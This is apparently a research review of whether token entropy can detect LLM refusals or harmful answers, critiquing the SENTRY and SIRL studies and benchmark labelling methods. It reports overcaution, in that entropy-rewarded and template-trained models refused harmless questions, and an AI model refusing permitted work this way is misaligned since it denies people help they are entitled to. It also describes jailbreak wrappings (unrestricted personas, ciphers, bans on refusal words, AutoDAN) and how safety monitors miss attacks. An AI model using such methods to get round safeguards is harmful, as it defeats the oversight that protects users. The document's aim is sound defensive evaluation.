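The remaining samples were incoherent or had no clear label. Refusals almost doubled, while coherent responses that did not refuse rose by only two percentage points. Howard and colleagues did not measure response entropy, but their results suggest that the predictability of a refusal's wording is a poor indicator of how firmly the model refuses.

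### Changing the form of the training responses

If templates cause the low entropy, removing them from the training data should raise it. Kim and Kim compared training with stock refusal statements to training with reasons alone, which tests this prediction. They fine-tuned each of four base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples.

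The model has written nothing before its first token, so the first-token entropies compare groups of prompts, whereas Shen and colleagues compared groups of responses. The table gives the entropy in nats, first for training with a stock statement and then for training with reasons alone.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 / 1.11 | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.76 |
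| Mistral-7B | 0.02 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 / 0.77 | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.64 |

The reversal between harmful and ordinary requests appears in every model. Entropy changes far less on ordinary requests than on harmful ones, so the new training data mainly affected the responses it was meant to shape. Each version of every model complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests, so weaker safety can't explain the reversal.

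This is the clearest causal evidence for the template account, because only the form of the training responses changed. However, Kim and Kim did not measure entropy over whole responses. A refusal that gives reasons may have about the same average entropy as any other short explanation. If so, the gap that Shen and colleagues found would shrink or vanish. It could also be smaller or absent in newer models that usually give a reason for refusing.

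### Rewarding low entropy

Shen and colleagues then used entropy as a training signal in a method called Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL). For each prompt, the model samples four responses. Each response's reward is the negative of its response entropy, so more predictable responses get higher rewards. SIRL normalizes each reward by subtracting the mean of the four and dividing by their standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive normalized rewards more likely and the others less likely.

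For example, if the four entropies are 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2 nats, the scores are about +1.13, +0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. If the first two responses are refusals and the others are harmful answers, the model learns to refuse more often. But the scores are relative, so if all four responses are harmful, the most predictable one still gets a positive score. The method works only if the model already refuses sometimes and its refusals have lower entropy than its harmful answers.

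Training used about 15,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, with no labels or example responses. A penalty limited how far each model moved from the original. After 30 training steps, Llama-3.2-3B resisted 100% of jailbreak attempts, up from 95.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B resisted 99.9%, up from 82.8%. This benchmark used attack prompts prepared in advance. Against RandomSearch, an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt for the target model, the trained Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89% of attempts.

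For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, Shen and colleagues also tried other rewards. The maths column gives scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Llama: attacks resisted | Llama: maths | Qwen: attacks resisted | Qwen: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.3% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 51.2% | 98.7% | 66.4% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 45.3% | 76.3% | 56.2% |
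| Random | 85.2% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 60.7% |
| Low perplexity | 98.7% | 50.8% | 97.6% | 65.5% |

The random reward had almost no effect on safety, so further training alone does not make a model safer. Rewarding high entropy made both models less safe, so the effect depends on whether the reward favors low or high entropy. Rewarding low perplexity, which is closely related to low entropy, worked almost as well as rewarding low entropy.

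None of these controls separates the effect of refusing from the effect of using stock phrases. If refusals are predictable only because of their wording, rewarding predictable text will still produce more of them, and rewarding unpredictable text will produce fewer. The six sample responses that Shen and colleagues print from Llama-3.2-3B after the training fit this explanation. All begin with "I can't" or "I cannot" and end by offering other help, five of them in nearly the same words. Before the training, the model had answered all six prompts.

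As training continued, the models became more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions, and their maths scores fell after an initial rise. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after 20 to 30 steps. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a general reasoning benchmark. Shen and colleagues did not test the models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so we can't tell how often the recommended version refuses by mistake.

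### Do models "know" when to refuse?

Shen and colleagues interpret the entropy gap as a sign that models intrinsically "know" when they should refuse. The simpler explanation is that refusals use stock phrases, which are predictable whatever led the model to use them. Comparing correct refusals with mistaken refusals of harmless requests helps to decide between the two. The mistaken refusals should have higher entropy if low entropy reflects a recognition of harm, but about the same entropy if it reflects stock wording.

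Kim and Kim's figures allow a rough test. With stock statements in its training data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of the harmless requests that look harmful. If its first-token entropy was 0.04 nats when it refused, as for harmful requests, and 0.62 when it answered, as for ordinary requests, the average would be 0.61 × 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.62, or about 0.27 nats. The measured value was 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.27 for Mistral-7B (measured 0.21), 0.20 for Gemma-2-9B (measured 0.20) and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B (measured 0.16).

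The estimate is crude, because the requests that a model answered may not have had the same entropy as ordinary ones. Still, the measured values are no higher than the calculated ones to two decimal places, so the mistaken refusals show no sign of extra uncertainty. The over-refusal in SIRL also suggests that low entropy does not mean a refusal is appropriate, since rewarding low entropy taught models to refuse harmless questions.

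Other tests by Kim and Kim suggest that superficial cues can trigger a stock opening. They blanked out the words of harmless but harmful-looking prompts one at a time to see which word most affected the first-token entropy of Llama-3.1-8B. In the version with stock statements, the most influential word was risky-sounding in 48 of 79 prompts, uninformative in 24, and conveyed what the user wanted in only 7. In the version with reasons alone, the most influential word conveyed what the user wanted in 78 of 79.

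In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training examples whose request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. A fixed opening can make a model worse at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones even when the opening doesn't express a refusal. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama-3.1-8B complied with 44% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 71% without the prefix and 39% with a refusal statement.

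There is better evidence for a narrower version of the claim, that before a model writes anything, its activations already indicate whether it will refuse. Howard and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. It predicted whether the greedy response would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across seven models. When they traced Qwen2.5-7B's predictions through its 28 layers, "sorry" became the most likely word only at layer 22 or 23. But the classifier predicts refusals whether or not the request is harmful, and it uses activations rather than entropy, so its success does not show that entropy indicates whether a model has recognised harm.

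## Does entropy separate harmful answers from harmless ones?

There is little evidence that entropy separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The most relevant experiment is by Rubenbauer and colleagues, who built a detector called SENTRY and tested it on eight open models. In six of them, responses to jailbreak prompts were much less predictable than answers to harmless prompts. However, three of the eight also appeared to answer most harmful requests without a jailbreak, and those responses were almost as predictable as the harmless answers. The researchers measured surprisal rather than entropy, and they used a keyword check to determine which attacks had succeeded. No published study appears to compare the entropy of harmful and harmless answers while excluding refusals and using labels from people or a judge model.

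### How SENTRY scores a response

SENTRY lets the model write ten tokens and then computes a score called TokenSAR (Token-Level Shifting Attention to Relevance), which other researchers had designed to detect wrong answers to questions:

TokenSAR = Σ wᵢ (−ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token that the model produced, and wᵢ is that token's weight. To find the weight, the software deletes the token from its sentence and checks how much the meaning changes:

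rᵢ = 1 − |similarity(sentence, sentence without token i)|

wᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rⱼ

Rubenbauer and colleagues measure similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They average the vectors in each version of the sentence and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their surprisals are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61 nats. If their relevances are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, the weights are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, and TokenSAR is 0.01 + 0.09 + 1.21, or 1.31. Swapping the relevances of the first and third tokens would lower TokenSAR to 0.37. The unweighted mean surprisal is 0.80 in both cases.

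The weights add up to one, so TokenSAR is a weighted mean of surprisal. It is not Shannon entropy, although Rubenbauer and colleagues call it a weighted token entropy. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, distinguishes the two quantities as "token entropy" and "mean token NLL" (negative log-likelihood).

SENTRY also uses greedy decoding, and greedy surprisal is only a lower bound on entropy. Harmless answers with low TokenSAR scores could therefore have higher entropy than the scores suggest, and the gap in entropy might be smaller than the gap in TokenSAR.

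### Scores by type of prompt

Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the harmless prompts, which cover creative, educational and technical subjects. The plain harmful requests came from AdvBench. The jailbreak prompts wrapped harmful requests in a long text that told the model to play an unrestricted character, communicate in a cipher, and avoid apologies and words such as "cannot" and "unable". The text also had colour names in odd brackets every few words. This text did not work on Llama 2, so the researchers gave it another one with random characters and a villain persona.

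The table gives the interquartile mean of TokenSAR, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered, according to a keyword check.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Plain harmful answered | Jailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
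| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

In the first six models, scores were roughly three to eight times as high for jailbreak prompts as for harmless ones. Llama 3 8B scored 0.15 on harmless prompts and 0.44 on jailbreak prompts, which correspond to typical top-token probabilities of about 86% and 64%. The scores were almost the same (0.13 and 0.45) when the model wrote up to 250 tokens, so the difference was not confined to the opening of the response.

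The Llama models refused nearly all the plain harmful requests, so for them the first two columns compare harmless answers with refusals. Refusals scored lower than harmless answers in Llama 2 and Llama 3 but higher in Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The refusal gap from the previous section is between refusals and harmful answers, so it doesn't imply that refusals are more predictable than harmless answers.

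According to the keyword check, Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, refused every harmful prompt, so there were no successful attacks to detect. Its scores for both kinds of harmful prompt were well below its score for harmless ones. The jailbreak wrapping still raised its score from 0.02 to 0.09. If all those responses were refusals, harmful content can't have caused the increase.

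SENTRY fails more clearly on Vicuna, whose responses to jailbreak prompts had lower scores than its harmless answers, although the keyword check counted 96% of the attacks as successful. Rubenbauer and colleagues expected SENTRY to work poorly on a model like Vicuna, which has had little safety training. In their account, jailbreak prompts make a model uncertain because they conflict with that training. If they are right, TokenSAR detects the conflict rather than harm, and a model that has never learned to refuse can give harmful answers with low scores.

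### Harmful requests without jailbreak wrapping

Mistral, Vicuna and the DeepSeek model seemed to answer most of the plain harmful requests, so their scores give the closest comparison of harmful with harmless answers. Their scores were only 0.02 (Mistral) and 0.04 (the other two) higher for those requests than for harmless prompts. For Mistral, the middle half of the scores ran from 0.06 to 0.20 for plain harmful requests and from 0.06 to 0.19 for harmless prompts.

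If the scores follow normal distributions, these quartiles imply an AUROC of about 0.56 for Mistral, 0.63 for Vicuna and 0.66 for DeepSeek. With 50 prompts per group, chance produces deviations from 0.5 of about 0.06, so the Mistral result is compatible with no difference. The other two suggest a weak relationship, but it may not come from harm, since AdvBench requests also differ from the harmless prompts in subject and style.

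Adding the wrapping raised the score by 0.45 for Mistral and 0.65 for DeepSeek, more than ten times the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on the wrapping. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not test this directly by putting harmless requests in the same wrapping.

A conflict with safety training also can't easily explain the results for these two models. If they readily answered plain harmful requests, the wrapped versions should have caused little conflict, yet the two models' scores rose as much as those of the Llama models. A simpler explanation is that a prompt full of bracketed colours and cipher instructions makes the start of a model's answer less predictable, whatever the request. This doesn't explain Vicuna, which received the same wrapping and became slightly more predictable.

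Unreliable labels weaken all of these comparisons. Rubenbauer and colleagues warn that the keyword check works poorly on Mistral and Vicuna because neither has a standard refusal phrase. Some of the 31 plain harmful requests that Mistral supposedly answered may have been refused in other words, in which case the score of 0.14 comes from an unknown mix of answers and refusals. The DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it has probably neither answered nor refused within the first ten tokens, and its 94% may mean only that its reasoning rarely starts with "I cannot".

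For DeepSeek's responses to jailbreak prompts, the lower quartile, interquartile mean and upper quartile of the scores are all 0.81, so at least half of the 50 responses had practically the same score. The wrapped prompts are identical except for the request and the inserted words, so under greedy decoding the model probably began most of its responses with the same ten tokens. If so, the score describes that shared opening, and the 50 responses are closer to one observation than to 50 independent ones.

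### How well the score works as a detector

SENTRY flags a response if its score exceeds the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model from Meta trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and with plain length-normalised surprisal, which they call predictive entropy. They then repeated the Llama Guard comparison on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts based on XSTest, a test set whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table gives F1 for detecting successful attacks.

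| Model | SENTRY, 50 of each | Llama Guard, 50 of each | Plain surprisal, 50 of each | SENTRY, 200 of each | Llama Guard, 200 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
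| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Falcon3 7B | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.25 |

SENTRY had a higher F1 than Llama Guard on every model except Vicuna in the smaller test, and on all seven models in the larger one. The larger test is more convincing because its harmless prompts also contain risky-sounding words, so the prompts' vocabulary is less likely to explain the result. But only the harmful requests had jailbreak wrapping, so the test can't separate the effect of harm from that of the wrapping.

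The comparison also puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage, because it judges content and the responses stop after ten tokens. An opening such as "Here is the answer in cipher code:" contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard therefore missed many attacks, catching half of them on Llama 3 8B and 2% on Llama 2. When it did flag a response, it was usually right, with a precision of 0.86 on Llama 3 8B against 0.72 for SENTRY. The results support using surprisal as an early warning, but they don't show that it recognises harmful answers better than a guard model.

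F1 also doesn't show how well SENTRY detected answers to plain harmful requests, meaning those without jailbreak wrapping. On DeepSeek its recall was 0.68, although at least three quarters of the jailbreak responses scored 0.81 or more, far above the threshold of 0.16. Recall could be that low only if the cases to catch also included the 47 plain harmful requests that the model supposedly answered. SENTRY would then have caught about 66 of 97 cases. If those 66 included all 50 jailbreak responses, it caught only 16 of the 47 plain requests, or 34%, while flagging about 25% of harmless answers. The same calculation for Mistral gives 12 of 31, or 39%. Both percentages would be somewhat higher if SENTRY missed some jailbreak responses. On DeepSeek, flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.79, slightly above SENTRY's 0.75.

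The threshold is also unstable. Rubenbauer and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from a public dataset of harmless and harmful requests, and counted a prompt as harmless if the model answered it. The interquartile mean entropy for the answered prompts was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the original 50 harmless prompts. The original threshold of 0.21 would flag roughly half of the answered prompts or more. Raising it to their 75th percentile, 0.34, would miss just over a quarter of the jailbreak responses. The prompts that the model refused had an interquartile mean of 0.21, only 0.03 lower than the answered prompts.

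Some of the separation may come from choices made on the test data. Rubenbauer and colleagues chose their method for measuring similarity between sentences because it separated the groups better on the same kinds of prompts they used to report their results. With that method, Llama 3 8B's scores were 0.13 for harmless prompts and 0.45 for jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.19 and 0.31 with a different method.

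### Using keywords to test a keyword-free detector

SENTRY's score doesn't use keywords, but the test results measure how well it agrees with a keyword check. This check counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of seven phrases, including "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm really sorry".

Testing entropy against keyword-based labels is circular. Stock refusals are predictable, so any measure of predictability will agree with the keyword check to some extent, even if it has no relationship to harm. A detector that matched the labels perfectly would only reproduce the keyword check, which takes less computation. The undecided responses contain no listed phrases, so they all get the same label, and AUROC can't be computed from a single class. The test therefore can't show whether entropy works on the responses for which a keyword-free detector would be most useful.

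The jailbreak prompts make the labels less accurate. The wrapping used for seven of the eight models forbids apologies and the words "cannot" and "unable", which rules out three of the seven refusal phrases. A model that refused while following these rules could easily be counted as a successful attack. Rubenbauer and colleagues also note that some models begin with the opening the attacker demanded and then refuse, so they search the first two sentences for refusal phrases. But ten tokens rarely contain two sentences, and a refusal that starts at the eleventh token is counted as a successful attack.

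A model may also fail to understand the prompt. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) has a separate label for responses in which the model could not decode the request and gave no harmful content. A keyword check would count such a response as a successful attack, and a confused response to a cipher prompt may well have high surprisal. SENTRY would then get credit for detecting a successful attack when the model was only confused.

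The main results of the same study come from a language model that judges the content of each response. The study includes a phrase-based rule only for comparison, because the rule has known defects. The rule counts a response as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase or has fewer than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. Nobody has yet checked either method against human labels.

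For Llama 3 8B, SENTRY's labels are probably close to correct. Rubenbauer and colleagues read 50 responses to the same jailbreak wrapping and counted 47 attacks as successful, while the keyword check counted all 50. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between jailbreak responses and harmless answers in that model. Better labels would not settle whether harm or wrapping caused the difference.

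### Does harmful text have higher surprisal in itself?

*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) comes closer to comparing the two kinds of answer without wrapping. It measured the log-perplexity (mean surprisal) of the response tokens in existing prompt-response pairs, some toxic and some benign. The pre-trained version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no safety training, gave similar values for both kinds of text. The safety-trained version had about the same perplexity as the pre-trained one, and sometimes lower, from the second to the eighth token of the toxic responses. Once a harmful answer has begun, its next words apparently do not have especially high surprisal under either model.

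This is evidence against the idea that harmful text is intrinsically unpredictable. It doesn't test a detector, because the models didn't write the responses. A model's own answer consists of tokens it assigned fairly high probabilities, while text from elsewhere may contain many it would never have generated. The measure is again surprisal, which for supplied text can differ greatly from entropy at the same positions.

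High randomness doesn't imply harm either. Howard and colleagues took prompts that their models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2. A panel of three judge models rated only 0.72% to 1.40% of the new responses harmful. Changing the temperature is different from changing the request, but the result shows that a model's answers can be very unpredictable and still almost always harmless.

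### The direction depends on the model and the attack

A detector that flags high entropy fails when harmful answers have lower entropy than harmless ones. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, found such reversals at the first response token. They used the probability of the most likely first token to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless prompts, treating low probability as a sign of an attack. Greedy first-token surprisal would give the same AUROC, because surprisal always rises as probability falls. The labels describe prompts, so an attack counts as an attack even if the model refuses it.

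| Model | AutoDAN attack | Handwritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.55 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that Vicuna 13B was almost always more certain of its first token after an AutoDAN prompt than after a harmless one. AutoDAN is an automated attack that revises a prompt until the model is likely to produce a chosen harmful response, so a successful attack should make the first token predictable. The Llama 2 models gave the opposite result under the same attack. Anyone using entropy to detect harmful responses would therefore need to know both the model and the attack to tell whether high or low entropy indicates danger.

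Chen and colleagues mostly corrected the reversal by adding a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt and raising the temperature before computing the probability. AUROC then ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 across the same models and attacks. Their example of the temperature effect also shows how entropy can differ from top-token probability. The top token has a probability of 0.73 with logits of 10, 9 and 1, and 0.79 with logits of 10, 8 and 8, so the second model state looks more certain. At a temperature of 2, the order reverses, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58. The second state already has higher entropy at the normal temperature, 0.67 nats compared with 0.58, which indicates less certainty. Entropy might therefore capture part of the benefit of raising the temperature, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

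Measures based on several responses also give conflicting results on whether harmfulness goes with higher or lower uncertainty. In *LightDefense*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025) reworded each query, collected the model's outputs and defined uncertainty as one minus their average similarity. Uncertainty had a correlation of −0.86 with the query's harmfulness, as rated by Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic text. More harmful queries therefore tended to produce less uncertainty, the opposite of SENTRY's assumption. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because harmful queries use specific, unambiguous language. Refusals could also explain it, since a model that refuses every version of a query in the same words will have very similar outputs. Because the ratings describe the queries and not the answers, the result doesn't show whether the low uncertainty came from harmful answers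 or refusals.

JailGuard, a detector for models that process images and text, assumes the opposite, that attacks lead to inconsistent outputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes how JailGuard missed some attacks because they consistently produced harmful answers to every version of the prompt. It also flagged some ambiguous but harmless inputs because their answers varied. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a similar risk for semantic entropy, called the "hardness confound", in which difficult but harmless prompts may also produce high entropy. Average token entropy could have the same problem when a harmless question has many reasonable answers.

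*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied false statements rather than harmful ones. It measured the mean token entropy of responses, using the 50 most probable tokens at each position. Some instructions to state falsehoods raised entropy by 0.09 to 0.23 nats in one model, but the direction of the change differed between models. Because the paper measured entropy itself, the inconsistent direction isn't specific to surprisal or repeated sampling.

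### Which harmless prompts serve as the comparison

How well a detector seems to work can depend on the choice of harmless prompts. *TERM* (2026) studied attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, not output entropy. It compared AdvBench's harmful requests first with school maths problems from GSM8K, then with ordinary harmless instructions. Across ten models, attention entropy separated the groups less well at many layers in the second comparison, and AUROC was near or below 0.5 for long stretches of layers. Maths problems differ from harmful requests in many ways besides harm, and those differences probably explain part of the better result with GSM8K.

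Mixing refusals with answers causes a similar problem on the harmful side. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that read a prompt or the model's activations on it, none of which measured entropy. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions, sampled eight responses to each from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, and used judge models to label which requests it answered. Two people confirmed the labels were accurate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. On the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 26% of refused requests but only 4% of answered ones. Most monitors still had an AUROC above 0.85 when Karne pooled all the requests. An entropy detector could also have a high overall score and still miss most harmful answers.

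The requests in this experiment used no ciphers or invented characters. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of these, two separate graders rated at least one answer harmful. If entropy rises mainly because jailbreak prompts are strange, it may not rise at all on these answers, but nobody appears to have measured it.

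## How can refusal wording, length and topic be ruled out as the cause?

To rule out these causes, a study has to compare harmful and harmless answers that are alike in wording, length and topic. Most published tests make an easier comparison, between harmful answers and a safe group that includes refusals. Their AUROC therefore depends heavily on how many refusals the safe group contains.

### How a mixed safe group misleads

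AUROC compares random pairs of one harmful answer and one safe response. If a share w of the safe responses are refusals, the safe response in a pair is a refusal with probability w and a harmless answer with probability 1 − w. The pooled value is therefore a weighted average:

AUROC (pooled) = w × AUROC (against refusals) + (1 − w) × AUROC (against harmless answers)

In a hypothetical example, entropy separates harmful answers from refusals with an AUROC of 0.95 and from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.5. If 75% of the safe responses are refusals, the pooled AUROC is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.84. Entropy then looks like a useful harm detector, even though it separates harmful answers from harmless ones no better than chance.

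The next table, also with invented numbers, keeps the 0.95 and changes the mixture. The last column shows a detector that does worse than chance on answers.

| Refusals in the safe group | Pooled AUROC if 0.5 against harmless answers | Pooled AUROC if 0.4 against harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

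If a study reports the pooled AUROC, the share of refusals and the AUROC against refusals, readers can calculate the AUROC against non-refusals. But this requires dividing by the share of non-refusals, so with 75% refusals, an error of 0.02 in the pooled AUROC becomes an error of 0.08. Reporting the two comparisons separately is much better.

### Labels from people or a judge model

Separate comparisons need labels that describe each response's content. People or a judge model can supply these labels, and either source avoids the circularity in SENTRY's tests.

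The source of the labels can greatly change a result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. For attacks that put the request in a language with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% with a keyword check and 2.7% with a Qwen3 judge that followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The keyword check presumably missed refusals in other languages because they contained none of the English phrases it searches for.

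Judge models make mistakes too. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared StrongREJECT's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the median rating of five people on 1,360 responses. The two agreed on 93.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. In a separate set of responses from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the judge wrongly rated three replies as harmful when they evaded the request in the voice of a jailbreak persona. If the persona's odd phrasing also raises entropy, errors like these will make entropy look like a better harm detector than it is.

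Judges also apply different standards. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging jailbreaks on one dataset and found large discrepancies. Under its own strict standard, a successful jailbreak must show an understanding of the malicious intent and give a complete answer. Its figures imply that only about 53% of the successful jailbreaks counted by the judge from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, met this standard. An entropy study should therefore state its definition of harm and check a sample of its labels against human judgments.

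Keeping only the responses on which all the labellers agree would remove the hardest cases and raise the AUROC of almost any detector. In human labels for HarmBench, three annotators disagreed on 113 of the 578 responses that Guo and colleagues used, or about a fifth.

### Excluding refusals

Once the responses have content labels, the researcher can drop every refusal, which sets w to zero. The researcher must also drop soft refusals and pseudo-compliance, since neither gives the user what they asked for.

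A keyword check is unsuitable for this step because it would also discard harmful answers that open with an apology and then comply. The apology is a predictable phrase, so these answers may have lower entropy than other harmful answers. If so, discarding them would make harmful answers look less predictable than they are.

Excluding refusals also requires a lot of data. If just under 10% of replies without a listed phrase give harmful help, as in the audit by Mishra and colleagues, a researcher would need about 520 such replies to find 50 harmful answers and about 2,100 to find 200. The harmful answers that remain are a selected group, because they come only from requests the model did not refuse. For a model with strong safety training, most of them may come from jailbreak prompts.

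### Masking refusal words and dropping the opening

Answers can also contain refusal wording, as in "I can't recommend this, but here is how it works". Masking excludes the tokens in such phrases from the average entropy. Dropping the first few tokens of every response also removes stock openings such as "Sure, here is".

There is good reason to treat the opening of a response separately. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and human preferences, sharply concentrates probability early in the response. It measured this with the branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average token entropy and gives the effective number of plausible next tokens.

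A predictable opening can also give short responses a lower average entropy than long ones. Suppose that the first five tokens of every response have an entropy of 0.05 nats and every later token has 0.60. A 20-token response then averages 0.46 nats and a 200-token response 0.59, though they have the same entropy at every position they share. If the researcher drops the first five tokens, both average 0.60.

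Masking refusal tokens only partly removes their influence. It excludes them from the average entropy, but the model still conditioned every later token on them, and the rest of a stock sentence stays predictable. Masking the whole sentence works better. Masking single words also removes content from some harmless answers, because words such as "harmful" and "illegal" appear in ordinary safety advice.

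Dropping the opening of a response can remove a real signal. Chen and colleagues could separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones fairly well in the Llama 2 models using only the first response token. A study should report results with and without the opening. If the gap appears only when the opening is included, the detector depends on how responses begin.

### Length as a competing baseline

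Refusals are often short and harmful answers are often long, so a detector could do well by counting characters. Guo and colleagues tested this in a side analysis in their study of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of a written reply. The study used 7,193 cases from 44 existing benchmarks to cover ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each kind of failure, one open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters produced the responses, and each benchmark's own scoring method, either a rule or a judge model, supplied the labels. The researchers collected Jev's answers in September 2026.

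Jev was compared with two simple baselines. The first was the length of the response in characters. Half the cases were used to decide whether long or short responses indicated failure, and the other half to test that rule, over 20 random splits. The second was a classifier based on the frequencies of words and word fragments, trained on labelled cases from the same benchmark. Jev was not trained on the benchmarks and was given only a general yes-or-no question about whether the response showed the failure.

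The jailbreak responses came from Phi-4-mini. The table gives the AUROC for separating the model's harmful answers from all its other responses to the same kinds of request, most of which were presumably refusals.

| Benchmark | Harmful cases | Length | Word frequencies | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 51 of 150 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 |
| JailbreakBench, with an automated attack | 15 of 64 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.963 |
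| StrongREJECT | 39 of 100 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.993 |

Response length has a median AUROC of 0.908 on three jailbreak benchmarks. Guo and colleagues left out a fourth because it had only one harmful case. Across all 38 usable benchmarks, the median for length was 0.508, which is close to chance. Length therefore isn't a general sign of bad behaviour, but it works on jailbreaks because it indicates whether the model complied. Guo and colleagues conclude that detecting refusals is partly a matter of length.

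Response length is a demanding baseline for entropy. The figures from Shen and colleagues imply an AUROC of between 0.65 and 0.91 for response entropy across their four models, in a similar comparison of harmful answers with mostly refusals. The models and prompts differ, so this doesn't prove that length is the better detector. But an AUROC of 0.85 for entropy doesn't show that entropy is worth computing unless the study also tests length on the same responses.

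Averaging entropy over tokens does not remove the influence of length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary prompts per task and correlated length with average token entropy among responses to the same prompt. For instruction-tuned models, the correlation was +0.61 for Qwen3-8B on coding, +0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B on coding and −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B on sentence completion. Since the sign changes with the model and the task, no single correction for length will work everywhere.

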